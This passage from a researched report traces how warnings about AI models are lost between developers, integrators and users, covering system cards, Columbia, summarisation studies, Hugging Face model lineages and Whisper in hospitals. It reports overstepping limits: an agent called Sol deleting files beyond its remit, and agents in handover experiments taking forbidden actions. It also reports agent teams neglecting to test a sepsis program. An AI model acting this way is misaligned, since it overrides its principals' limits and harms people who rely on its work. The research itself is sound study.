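The controls in the table are plausible but untested. Before publishing them, OpenAI would need to check that they reduce data loss without making the agent useless. It also can't write controls for every integrator's product. For the products it doesn't cover, OpenAI could state the condition to meet, such as no unapproved deletions outside the project, and let the integrator decide how to meet it.

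### Why developers write less than this

The rewritten caveat is several times as long as the original sentence, and the GPT-5.6 card already runs to 80 pages. If OpenAI treated every finding this way, the important caveats would be even harder to find. A developer has to rank them, and could reasonably do so by how bad the harm is and whether the reader has to do something about it. By those criteria, Sol's overreach warrants the longer caveat, while a minor change in a benchmark score can stay on page 60.

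Four of the six "most important things to know" at the top of OpenAI's card describe the company's own safeguards and testing. These may reassure a regulator but give a deployer nothing to act on. A summary for deployers could describe the behaviour and the control for it in two sentences, with a link to the rest.

Software might help with length. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes system cards that both people and programs can read. Each card would link known hazards to mitigations and record the date and reason for each model change, so an operations team could connect a hazard to its own emergency procedures. Someone still has to supply the content, though, and the untouched templates on Hugging Face suggest that developers may not fill in the cards.

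Developers may also have legal reasons to stay vague. A precise caveat is a written record that the company knew about a fault, and if it names a control, a customer could read that as a promise that the control is enough. But vagueness is also risky if the company knew more than it wrote and a customer came to harm.

A system card usually comes out with the product, when a company has the least commercial interest in publicising that the new model is worse than the old one at something. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing such a finding. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major companies want to avoid a very low transparency score but have little incentive to earn a high one. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy to prepare a report. Another argued that this kind of transparency is inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, yet the three highest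 scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

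## Why warnings weaken when people pass them on

Even if OpenAI had published the longer caveat about Sol, with all seven parts, a technical writer at an integrator would have cut it down for a product page, an administrator would have reduced the page to a line in an email, and a team leader might have mentioned the email in a meeting. Each would have had a good reason to shorten it. Researchers studied what is lost at such steps long before AI, in organisations and in laboratory conversations, and they have recently begun running the same experiments on AI models.

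### Uncertainty absorption

In *Organizations* (1958), the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called the basic mechanism uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. For example, a manager hears that a part is safe, but not that two of the six tests were ambiguous. Without the test results, the manager can hardly check the conclusion and mostly has to decide whether to trust the person who drew it.

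Organisations have to summarise information as they pass it on, because a director who reviewed every test result would have no time to make decisions. This causes trouble when a summary omits a doubt that would have changed the decision, because the recipient can't tell that anything is missing. OpenAI did a little of this summarising when it described Sol's rates of overreach as "low", and people who quoted the card repeated that word.

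March and Simon's theory was based on little measurement. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that pass work to each other. An agent may have several plausible answers but can pass only one to the next agent, which receives a guess in the same form as a fact.

### The Columbia slide

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers at NASA and its contractors tried to assess the damage. They used Crater, a model that estimates how deeply debris will dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and Boeing summarised the analysis on slides. On 1 February Columbia broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

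The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report reproduced one of the slides, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The title meant that the model tended to predict more damage than tests had produced, which a busy manager would take as good news. The engineers put their main doubt at the bottom, writing in the last bullet point that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". On the lowest line, they gave the volume of the foam ramp on the tank as 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test pieces as 3 cubic inches.

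The engineers were applying the model to an object up to 640 times as large as the ones in the tests. The whole ramp did not come off, but the piece that did was still hundreds of times as large as the test objects. Boeing did document this condition on the test result. A title such as "Foam up to 640 times larger than anything tested" would have conveyed it to someone who read nothing else.

A manager then condensed the engineers' briefing into a short spoken summary for the team in charge of the mission, and the board found that the summary left out the assumptions and uncertainties. The board's report also criticised NASA for using slides in place of technical papers. The design critic Edward Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, called that passage "astonishing" and took it as a sign that the board was fed up with PowerPoint.

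A better slide might not have saved the crew, though. The engineers had concluded that Columbia could land safely, so they had already discounted much of the uncertainty before they briefed anyone. Their slide was also about tiles, but the fatal damage was to the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's text, as republished by Spaceflight Now, NASA staff made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and there were at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. Managers would probably have learned more from pictures than from any rewording of the slide. The board also traced how managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem, an example of the normalisation of deviance, which a later section covers.

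### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (not the Vaughan who wrote about Codex) studied an earlier shuttle disaster in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Challenger broke up in 1986 after rubber seals failed in cold weather. She argued that the evidence about the seals could go unnoticed without anyone hiding it, which she called structural secrecy. NASA and its contractors had divided the work among specialised units, each with its own documents, and presentations got shorter as they moved up the hierarchy, so few people could see enough of the evidence at once to recognise a pattern.

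Unlike uncertainty absorption, it doesn't require anyone to summarise anything. The person who knows about a fault may not know who needs to hear about it. OpenAI's testers had no list of the people who ran Codex with full access, and those people had no reason to think a tester knew something useful to them.

Companies that build AI products in a chain have the same problem. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know a model's limits and failure modes but not how customers will use it, while users know how they will use it but may not know its limits. They think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that knowledge of risks stays inside each company. Some risks arise only when components from different companies interact, so better communication alone would not reveal them. Reed and colleagues are lawyers making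 an argument about regulation, and did not measure how often this happens.

People within a single company can also fail to act on information. OpenAI acknowledged in a report on its July 2026 security incident that some early internal signals could have triggered an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### When everyone has the warning and nobody acts

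A warning that reaches a whole group can have no effect because each member expects someone else to deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom while another student seemed to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

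Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar in AI agents. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made this target impossible to meet, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

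With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. Agents in a team tested the finished program less often and noticed missed patients less often. When they did notice, they were more likely to leave the problem to someone else or explain it away. Across the five models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

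The evidence from a second task was weaker. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for just one of the five models. All the models were Claude models.

A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but neither chat nor having agents review each other's work consistently closed the gap. The most effective remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. If human teams behave the same way, a company that emails a caveat to all its programmers should also name one person who has to act on it.

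### Retelling a warning along a chain of people

Researchers study how a message changes as people pass it on by using a transmission chain, a controlled version of the children's game of telephone. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes at a computer reading six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical with disputed side effects. After the experimenters shut down the computer, the reader discussed triclosan with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on.

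Moussaïd and colleagues identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations and tracked each one. In the chain they present as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all of them distorted. People along the chain added seven new pieces, two of which also reached the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest in the first two conversations. After that, each piece had about a 20% chance of being lost at each step.

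Facts about side effects lasted no longer than personal anecdotes. Different details also survived in different chains, with people in one ending up talking about breastfeeding and people in another about Greenpeace protests. A developer therefore can't count on people remembering the most important caveat.

The tone of the message lasted longer than its content. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, about 24% of the negative statements about triclosan and 11% of the positive ones remained by the tenth conversation. People who thought the chemical was dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts, and their listeners became more worried in turn. In computer simulations, a neutral message passed among worried people soon became alarming.

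A warning can become more exaggerated as well as vaguer when people retell it. Some commentators overstated the risk from Sol, for example. A deployer who finds that one warning was overblown may pay less attention to the next.

The participants were strangers talking from memory about a chemical they had no responsibility for. Staff who forward a document will probably lose less of a warning. But team meetings and phone calls are much like the experiment, and a caveat is likely to pass through a few of them.

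### Summaries written by AI

An administrator with an 80-page system card may well ask an AI model for a summary. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific abstracts and articles, looking for conclusions that had become broader. A summary might drop a quantity, so that a finding about some patients became one about patients in general. It might also restate a past-tense result in the present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation.

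Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort. The number rose to 65 when ChatGPT-4o summarised them, and to 80 when Peters and Chin-Yee told it to avoid inaccuracies. Across the tests, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of medical articles as in human experts' summaries of the same articles.

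Some of these changes are harmless. Few readers would be misled by "the drug reduces pain" in place of "the drug reduced pain". The models tested are also old now, but tests on newer ones have found related problems.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite single-sentence scientific findings as news and checked whether the new version sounded more or less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the level of certainty in 56% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 46% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Gemini usually made the finding sound more certain, whereas GPT-5.4 more often made it sound less certain. Journalists writing about the same findings changed the level of certainty in 24% of cases, although they had not been given the same task. Certainty is hard to judge, and the study's human raters often disagreed.

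Repeated paraphrasing can make statements sound more certain than a single paraphrase does. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. But with scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round.

Making a caveat sound more certain can either strengthen or weaken it. A model that turns "Sol may delete files" into "Sol deletes files" strengthens the warning, but one that turns "rates stayed low in our internal tests" into "rates are low" strengthens the reassurance and drops the condition. System cards contain plenty of sentences of both types.

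Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a telephone game with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They told each copy of the model to share the important parts of a message with the next. They started with a 195-word news story that contained 26 facts and other details, and repeated the chain 100 times. After 100 relays, an average of about nine details remained, and most of the loss happened in the first 20. Place names always survived, but about half of the hedges disappeared at the first relay.

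In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara used ten texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. All ten drifted toward the same moderate tone. So a model that removes the "perhaps" from a cautious sentence may also soften an emphatic one, which is how most people would write a serious warning. Human readers nonetheless rated texts that had been through the chains as more credible and polished.

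Caveats can be lost before any AI is involved, when a document's own summary leaves them out. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion section. The study covered one model and a small set of journals. A system card's opening summary poses a similar risk. An AI model that read only the six points at the front of the GPT-5.6 card could summarise them perfectly and still miss the advice to supervise.

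Better instructions help somewhat. When Belem and colleagues added several lines to their prompt, including one that told the models to preserve the original level of certainty, the share of distorted news rewrites fell from 64% to 42%. A general request for accuracy backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, so it may help to name exactly what the model should keep, though many summaries will still need checking.

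### From a requirement to a suggestion

A warning can also become weaker as it is passed on, even if it still mentions the same issue. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using AI agents doing simulated office work. In one example, a reviewing agent correctly finds that the security team must approve a document before it can go to an outside company. The handover note still includes the approval, but only as a formality. The next agent reads the note, acknowledges that approval is missing, and asks to send the document anyway.

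When the researchers passed the reviewer's finding on unchanged, it always survived and the next agent never chose a forbidden action. When the note left the unresolved approval for someone later in the process to resolve, the requirement lost its force in 77% of cases, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 61%. Repeated compression weakened the requirement more often (97%) but led to fewer forbidden actions (32%). An agent can avoid a forbidden action even when the note has weakened the requirement, so a deployer that checks only outcomes may not notice the problem in its handovers.

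Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of damaged notes by restoring the instruction to stop, the condition to meet, the person who can approve, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. In a related test, restoring only the instruction to stop also brought the rate to zero, but restoring only the condition left it at 73%. The agents' instructions were to treat anything short of a clear stop as advice, which probably exaggerates the effect, though people often read documentation that way too.

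### The arithmetic of five handovers

If each handover keeps 80% of the caveats that reach it, the share left after *n* handovers is 0.8 to the power of *n*, which is 64% after two and 33% after five. Sol's caveat would need about five handovers to reach a programmer who uses GitHub Copilot: from the testers to the body of the system card, then to the card's opening summary, GitHub's documentation, the administrator and the programmer. If OpenAI started with 30 caveats, about 10 would reach the programmer.

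The 80% figure is illustrative, although it happens to match the later steps in the triclosan chains. Nobody has measured the rate for system cards.

The calculation assumes that the handovers are independent, so a caveat that has survived four is as likely to be lost at the fifth as any other. In practice, some caveats are more likely to survive than others. At the extreme, if a fifth of caveats disappeared at the first handover and the rest always got through, 80% would be left at the end. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains showed a somewhat similar pattern. At a steady loss of 20% per relay, none of the 26 details would have lasted 100 relays, but about nine did. The surviving details were mostly names and places, though. If caveats are lost as easily as the hedges in that experiment, half at each handover, only 3% would survive five handovers.

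The losses multiply because each person works from the previous person's version. A programmer who opens a link to the original text is only one handover away from the developer, however many people forwarded the link, and at the same 80% rate would take in 80% of the caveats. If half of the programmers open the link and the other half rely on what they were told, they would take in about 56% of the caveats on average, compared with 33% without a link. This assumes that the link survives every handover, but it is more likely to survive than a paragraph of conditions because people can copy it without understanding it.

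*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides the best experimental support for going back to the source. AI agents took turns at small text-based puzzles with hidden rules, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. When each agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own turn, the agents in the chain learned less than a single agent that kept its full history. When the writers could read the full record of earlier turns, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of that loss on the puzzles where it was largest. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list made little difference. The agents were passing on lessons they had worked out for themselves, so the result may not apply exactly to a caveat that a developer has already written. But it suggests that repeated summarising does more damage than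 brevity, so an administrator writing a one-line warning should work from the system card rather than from a colleague's email about it.

Checking a claim against its source also catches errors that have already spread. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked current models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied various new research questions. In 43 cases the models claimed that an existing paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong, typically because the paper differed in several important ways. When Zyskind had the models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. A deployer could similarly give an AI the original caveat and the shortened version and ask what has changed.

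Many people won't open a link, especially one to the front page of an 80-page PDF, so the link should go to the relevant paragraph. For readers who never click, the message should also include the instruction itself, such as "do not give this model access to live databases", and leave the evidence and conditions to the source. Even a good link doesn't help someone who downloads a copy of a model without its documentation, which is common in the software repositories that the next section examines.

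## What is lost when models are copied, adapted and built into software

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and publish the result. Each new version gets its own web page, and whoever publishes it decides what to write there. Researchers can therefore compare a copy's documentation with the original's, whereas they rarely have access to the emails and meetings inside a company. Four studies have made this comparison on a large scale, all using Hugging Face and three also using GitHub. The researchers measured things that a program can find easily: the length of a model card, the type of licence, a copyright notice, or the name of a model that a security scanner had flagged. They did not track caveats directly in any of the studies.

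### From base model to application

A typical chain starts when a developer publishes a base model with a card. Someone else fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, and publishes the new version. A third person may quantize that version, storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on a cheaper computer. A programmer then writes an application that loads the quantized version.

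These families can grow large. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 146 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, in a family tree spanning five generations. Thirteen compressed copies and five fine-tuned models came directly from IBM's model, and all the later generations descended from just two of those fine-tuned models. Some other families on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

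On Hugging Face, a model's card is a README file that the site displays as the model's page. The licence is usually a label at the top of that file. When someone publishes a fine-tuned version, the original card stays on the original page, and the new page may have only a tag naming the original model. The code for an application that uses the model is often on GitHub, where one line refers to the model by name. The program downloads the model's files when it runs, so a programmer who copied that line from a tutorial may never have opened the model's page.

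A caveat on IBM's page can therefore reach the programmer either because everyone along the chain copies it or because the programmer follows the tags back to the original card.

### Shorter cards down the family tree

Laufer and colleagues collected data on all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, about two thirds of which had a model card. When a parent model and a model derived from it both had cards, the parent's card was about twice as long on average. The difference was about 5,000 characters, or roughly 600 words, which is as long as the complete cards that Liang and colleagues wrote for their download experiment.

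About 30% of derived models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These words appeared only on the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour), so training software probably wrote them. Such software can fill in the training settings and scores, but it won't copy the parent model's caveats unless somebody has programmed it to.

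Models fine-tuned from the same parent also resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Laufer and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes follow a common direction rather than being random. If caveats follow the same pattern, a caveat missing from one fine-tuned model's card is probably missing from most of its siblings' cards too.

Length is a crude measure of what readers lose, however, because someone who fine-tunes a model may cut the benchmark tables and keep the limitations. A few very long cards can also distort an average, and the longest on the site has 18 million characters. Some changes are corrections. Derived models tend to list fewer languages than their parents, which is appropriate if someone fine-tuned them only on English.

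Copying the parent model's text can cause a different problem. The copied caveats, like those in the duplicated risk sections that Rao and colleagues found, may describe faults the new model doesn't have and leave out its actual faults.

### Licences that restrict use

Some AI licences include restrictions that resemble caveats about uses to avoid. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, rules out sexually explicit content and requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the licence. Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it, and found that the licence changed in 15% of them. When the Gemma licence changed, it was most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences without such restrictions.

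*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from models into applications. The researchers took 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files that named them. They then analysed the code's structure to confirm that it loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 software projects using 6,999 models.

Under a set of compatibility rules, the application's licence conflicted with the model's in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%). In 85% of these conflicts, a model with an AI-specific licence, which typically restricts use, was built into an application with a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to an application with the same type of licence.

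The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules used to identify conflicts. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two existing sets of rules to the same stage, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2% of links. They argue that the older rules don't account for the terms of AI-specific licences, which commonly require an application to include the model's licence even if its own code has a different one. That is a good reason to prefer the new rules, but most of the reported conflicts therefore depend on one interpretation of one family of licences.

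An application's author can also release their own code under a permissive licence and put the model's terms in a separate file, so a difference between the application's licence type and the model's doesn't prove that users never saw those terms. Many projects contain only the model's name, not a copy, which makes it less clear what their authors have to pass on. A later section covers whether anyone can enforce these restrictions.

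### Copyright notices

Permissive licences let people do almost anything with a model as long as they keep the licence text and the copyright notice. The notice is usually a single line with a year and a name, so a program can check whether it has survived word for word. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) applied this check to chains that lead from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model.

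They assembled 124,278 such chains and first checked whether each component included the full licence text and a copyright notice. Among the chains with permissive licences throughout, only 132 of 4,077 models (3.2%) had both, compared with 2.3% of datasets and 74.2% of applications. One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was part of 907 applications but included no licence text for their developers to copy.

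They then took the few datasets and models that had both items and looked for their notices in the models and applications built from them. Models included the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases (27.59%), and applications included the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 (5.75%).

These samples are much smaller than the total of 124,278 chains. With 58 cases, the true rate for datasets could easily be anywhere from 18% to 40%, and the range is wider if several cases involve the same dataset. The rate for applications is more precise, but all 2,104 cases trace back to at most 132 models, so a few popular models may account for much of the result. The search looked for exact wording, so it would have missed an application that credited the model in other words.

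Jewitt and colleagues suggest that applications include their own licences so much more often because of how the two platforms are designed. Programmers on GitHub conventionally put a file called LICENSE at the top of a project, whereas on Hugging Face the licence is mostly a label or a mention in the README. A standard file for caveats may likewise help developers to write them down, but it may not do much to get other people to pass them on. Most application authors who had a LICENSE file for their own work still dropped the notices of the models they used.

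### Warnings about unsafe models

A security warning is much closer to a caveat than a copyright notice is. Some model files can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, so an attacker can hide malicious code in one. The security company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face for this and other dangers. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced the 16,977 models the company had flagged by January 2026.

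They found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) named in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects. The models also appeared in 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face. People had fine-tuned 136 of them into 419 new models, and the scanner had flagged 43 of those as well. More of the new models may have inherited the problem, because many may never have been scanned.

The most widely used flagged model, apart from those meant for software testing, was a classifier that labels text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub projects. Of the 24 models fine-tuned from it, only four had switched to a safer file format, and most had not been scanned. Someone who downloads one of the others could be exposed to the original flaw without seeing any warning.

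A project can name a model without ever loading it, so Nguyen and colleagues examined code that loads flagged models in ways relevant to the reported danger. In 553 of the 554 places they found, the safeguard was missing or switched off. About half used functions that have no safeguard to switch on. In most of the rest, the programmer had left out or disabled an available setting. These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, since newer versions of some libraries apply the safer setting by default.

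The study also can't show how many programmers ignored a warning. Some may have added the model before the scanner flagged it, and others may have copied the code without visiting the model's page. Both explanations fit the main finding that the warning stays on that page while the model spreads. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software packages, where automatic tools alert programmers to flaws discovered in components they already use. They suggest showing a model's warning when a program requests the download. Many AI libraries rely on the same few download functions, so changing those functions would cover a lot of software.

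### Errors that build up along a supply chain

In the studies so far, people dropped information, but they can also pass it on in a less accurate form. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, analysed this mathematically, using the example of an employer who must explain why an AI hiring tool rejected an applicant. The tool combines components from several companies, such as one that extracts text from a CV and one that predicts how good the candidate is.

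An explanation here is a set of numbers showing how much the result would change if each fact about the applicant changed slightly. The employer can't examine the other companies' models, so each company explains its own component and the next company combines that explanation with its own. Suppose a supplier reports that an extra year of experience adds 2 points to a candidate's quality score, and the employer finds that each of those points adds 3 points to the hiring score. The combined explanation is that an extra year of experience adds 6 points to the hiring score.

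Each company estimates its numbers from a limited set of trials, so each adds some random error. Hopkins and colleagues compared the combined explanation with the one a company would get if it had access to the whole system. They measured the expected squared difference between the two and proved an upper limit for it. In simplified notation, if the limit after *k* companies is *e*(*k*), then

*e*(*k* + 1) = (*a* + *s*) × *e*(*k*) + *b* × *s*

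Here *s* is the new error each company adds, *a* is the limit on how strongly a component can amplify changes in its input, and *b* is the limit on the size of the true explanation. All three are on a squared scale.

For example, if *a* and *b* are 1, and *s* and the first company's error are both 0.1, the limit rises from 0.10 to 0.21, 0.33, 0.46 and 0.61 over five companies. The true explanation has a size of at most 1 on this scale, so an error of 0.61 is large. Most of the 0.61 comes from addition, since five errors of 0.1 add up to 0.5. Compounding matters more in longer chains. After ten companies, the limit is 1.59, compared with 1.0 from addition alone.

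The error doesn't have to keep growing. If each component dampens changes in its input, so that *a* is 0.5, the limit on the error rises from 0.10 to 0.16, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23, and never exceeds 0.25. The limit grows without end only if *a* + *s* is at least 1.

Hopkins and colleagues also ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data. The combined explanations generally became less accurate as chains got longer and as each company used more suppliers. Rejected applicants who followed the explanations would have had to change more about themselves to get a different result.

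This analysis applies best to numbers that each company recalculates. For example, an integrator might use the failure rates that its suppliers publish to estimate how often its own product fails. The errors in those rates would build up, so the integrator would do better to test the finished product. A caveat in words is different because people can copy it exactly, however many companies it passes through.

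### How well these measures stand in for caveats

The share of caveats that reach an application could be higher or lower than the 5.75% for copyright notices. It could be higher because programmers have more reason to keep a caveat. A warning that a model fails on long documents could save them days of work, whereas they lose nothing practical by leaving out a copyright line. It could be lower because a copyright notice is short, has fixed wording and comes with a legal duty to preserve it, and most caveats have none of these advantages. It's hard to say which effect is stronger.

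A short card may also be adequate if it links to the parent model's card. By the reasoning in the previous section, a link could even be better than a copy, though it would count as a loss in a comparison of card lengths. With only a link, however, the reader must work out which caveats still apply.

That can be difficult, because fine-tuning may remove a fault or bring one back. In a second experiment, Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, some of them with a constraint intended to make the model fair to different groups. They found that fine-tuning could undo the fairness built into the base model. A developer's test result may therefore no longer hold for a fine-tuned version, even if the card for that version quotes it accurately.

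Many derived models also have almost no users. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face accounted for 97.6% of downloads. An average over all models, such as the one for card length, therefore includes many copies whose missing caveats affect hardly anyone. This is less of a problem for the application studies because they start from models that programmers have put into their code.

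Some copies are more popular than the originals, though. Among models published in the year to August 2025, those from lmstudio-community, a group that publishes compressed versions of other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads (16.4%). The Chinese developer DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. Many developers now reach their users through what Longpre and colleagues call a new layer of intermediaries, so the model cards on these few accounts probably matter more than those on a million neglected copies.

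Together, the studies are strong evidence that a model's documentation isn't passed on with it unless someone makes sure it is, but only weak evidence of how many caveats get lost.

### Measuring the loss directly

To study this loss directly, researchers could choose a few hundred popular base models, divide each card into separate caveats, and look for every caveat in the cards of derived models and the documentation of applications. They would record whether the next person had kept, weakened, linked to or dropped each one. If fine-tuning might have fixed the fault a caveat describes, they would need to rerun the developer's test, since dropping a caveat that no longer applies is good practice.

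They would also need to weight the results by downloads and stop a few popular models from dominating the sample. To measure a survival rate of around 20% to within three percentage points, they would need about 700 independent cases, compared with the 58 in the audit of dataset notices.

This would show whether the text survives but not whether anyone acts on it. Security flags could help measure that if the scanner records when it raised them. Researchers could compare how often programmers add a model to their projects before and after a scanner flags it, and count how many later remove it. Hugging Face could also experiment by showing the warning to a random half of users who try to download a flagged model, then comparing how many in each group go ahead with the download.

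These methods are much harder to apply to closed models such as GPT-5.6, which customers can use only through a company's product or servers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships between about 9,700 organisations, but it notes that such documents leave out private deals. An outsider may be unable to tell which model a vendor's product contains, let alone which of the developer's caveats the vendor passed on.

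## What is lost when a vendor stands in between: cases from hospitals and police

After something goes wrong, reporters, lawyers or a hospital's own researchers sometimes obtain records from a vendor's supply chain. Such records exist for a speech transcription model that doctors use, for police face recognition, and for a hospital alarm that predicts sepsis. In all three cases, people acted on output that reached them through another organisation's product or report, so a written caveat could have been lost in at least one handover.

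### Whisper and the doctor's note

Whisper is a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in September 2022 and that anyone can download. The card on OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3-turbo* page, which the Hugging Face team partly wrote and partly copied from the original card, includes the advice "We recommend against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". OpenAI also urges users to test the model thoroughly in their own setting before deploying it. Later in the card, OpenAI warns that Whisper may hallucinate, or write down things nobody said. It guesses that this happens because the model predicts the next word as well as transcribing the sound.

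A hospital would have had trouble applying this caveat. The card doesn't mention medicine or give a rate for invented text. It's also unclear whether writing up a consultation counts as a "decision-making context", since the note isn't itself a decision but the next doctor may choose a drug after reading it.

The advice also changed as others repeated it. In the Associated Press investigation *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) wrote that OpenAI had warned that the tool "should not be used" in high-risk domains, which is firmer than a recommendation. IT Brew reported that OpenAI's guidelines allowed use "with caution in high-risk domains", which is much weaker.

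The weaker wording also appears in Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large*, an entry in the company's catalogue of models for cloud customers. Microsoft notes there that ChatGPT generated the summary, so IT Brew's version of OpenAI's advice may have come from an AI paraphrase. The summary also omits the warning about invented text and suggests that the cost of transcription may hold back surveillance projects, whereas OpenAI expected that cost would not be the limiting factor. Microsoft's entry for a later version of the model, *openai-whisper-large-v3*, has no warning about high-risk domains. In both entries, Microsoft tells customers to review the original card, where they would have found the stronger advice.

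How binding OpenAI's advice was depended on how a company obtained the model. In *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, Fox quotes an OpenAI spokesperson explaining that the usage policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of Whisper on OpenAI's own platform, while the model card only recommends against them for those who download the model. Hint Health, a clinical software vendor, had added the platform version to its app so that doctors could record and transcribe consultations. It is unclear whether OpenAI regarded that as a prohibited use.

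The company Nabla built a medical transcription tool on Whisper. Burke and Schellmann reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, and that it had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. In a blog post two days later, Nabla (2024) put the figures at more than 45,000 clinicians and 9 million visits.

Nabla's product reminded clinicians to review and edit each note before exporting it. That is sensible, but it applies only after a clinic has decided to use the model, and OpenAI's advice is about whether to use it in a clinic at all.

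Doctors also had little to check the notes against, because Nabla erased the original audio by default. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the Associated Press, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla replied that storing every consultation would create worse privacy problems, and that doctors review the note soon after the visit, while they still remember it. Doctors can store the audio of a visit if their employer's policy allows it and the patient consents.

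### How often Whisper invented text

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested Whisper on recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and a control group without it. They divided the speech of 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran the segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. They then looked for places where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%.

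"Careless Whisper: Speech-to-Text Hallucination Harms" found that Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from a control group. It classed 38% of the affected transcripts as harmful, for example because the invented text described violence, a false relationship or a made-up health condition. When one speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and killing people. Whisper was more likely to invent text when recordings had longer silences, which is a concern for medicine because ill and elderly patients may pause more.

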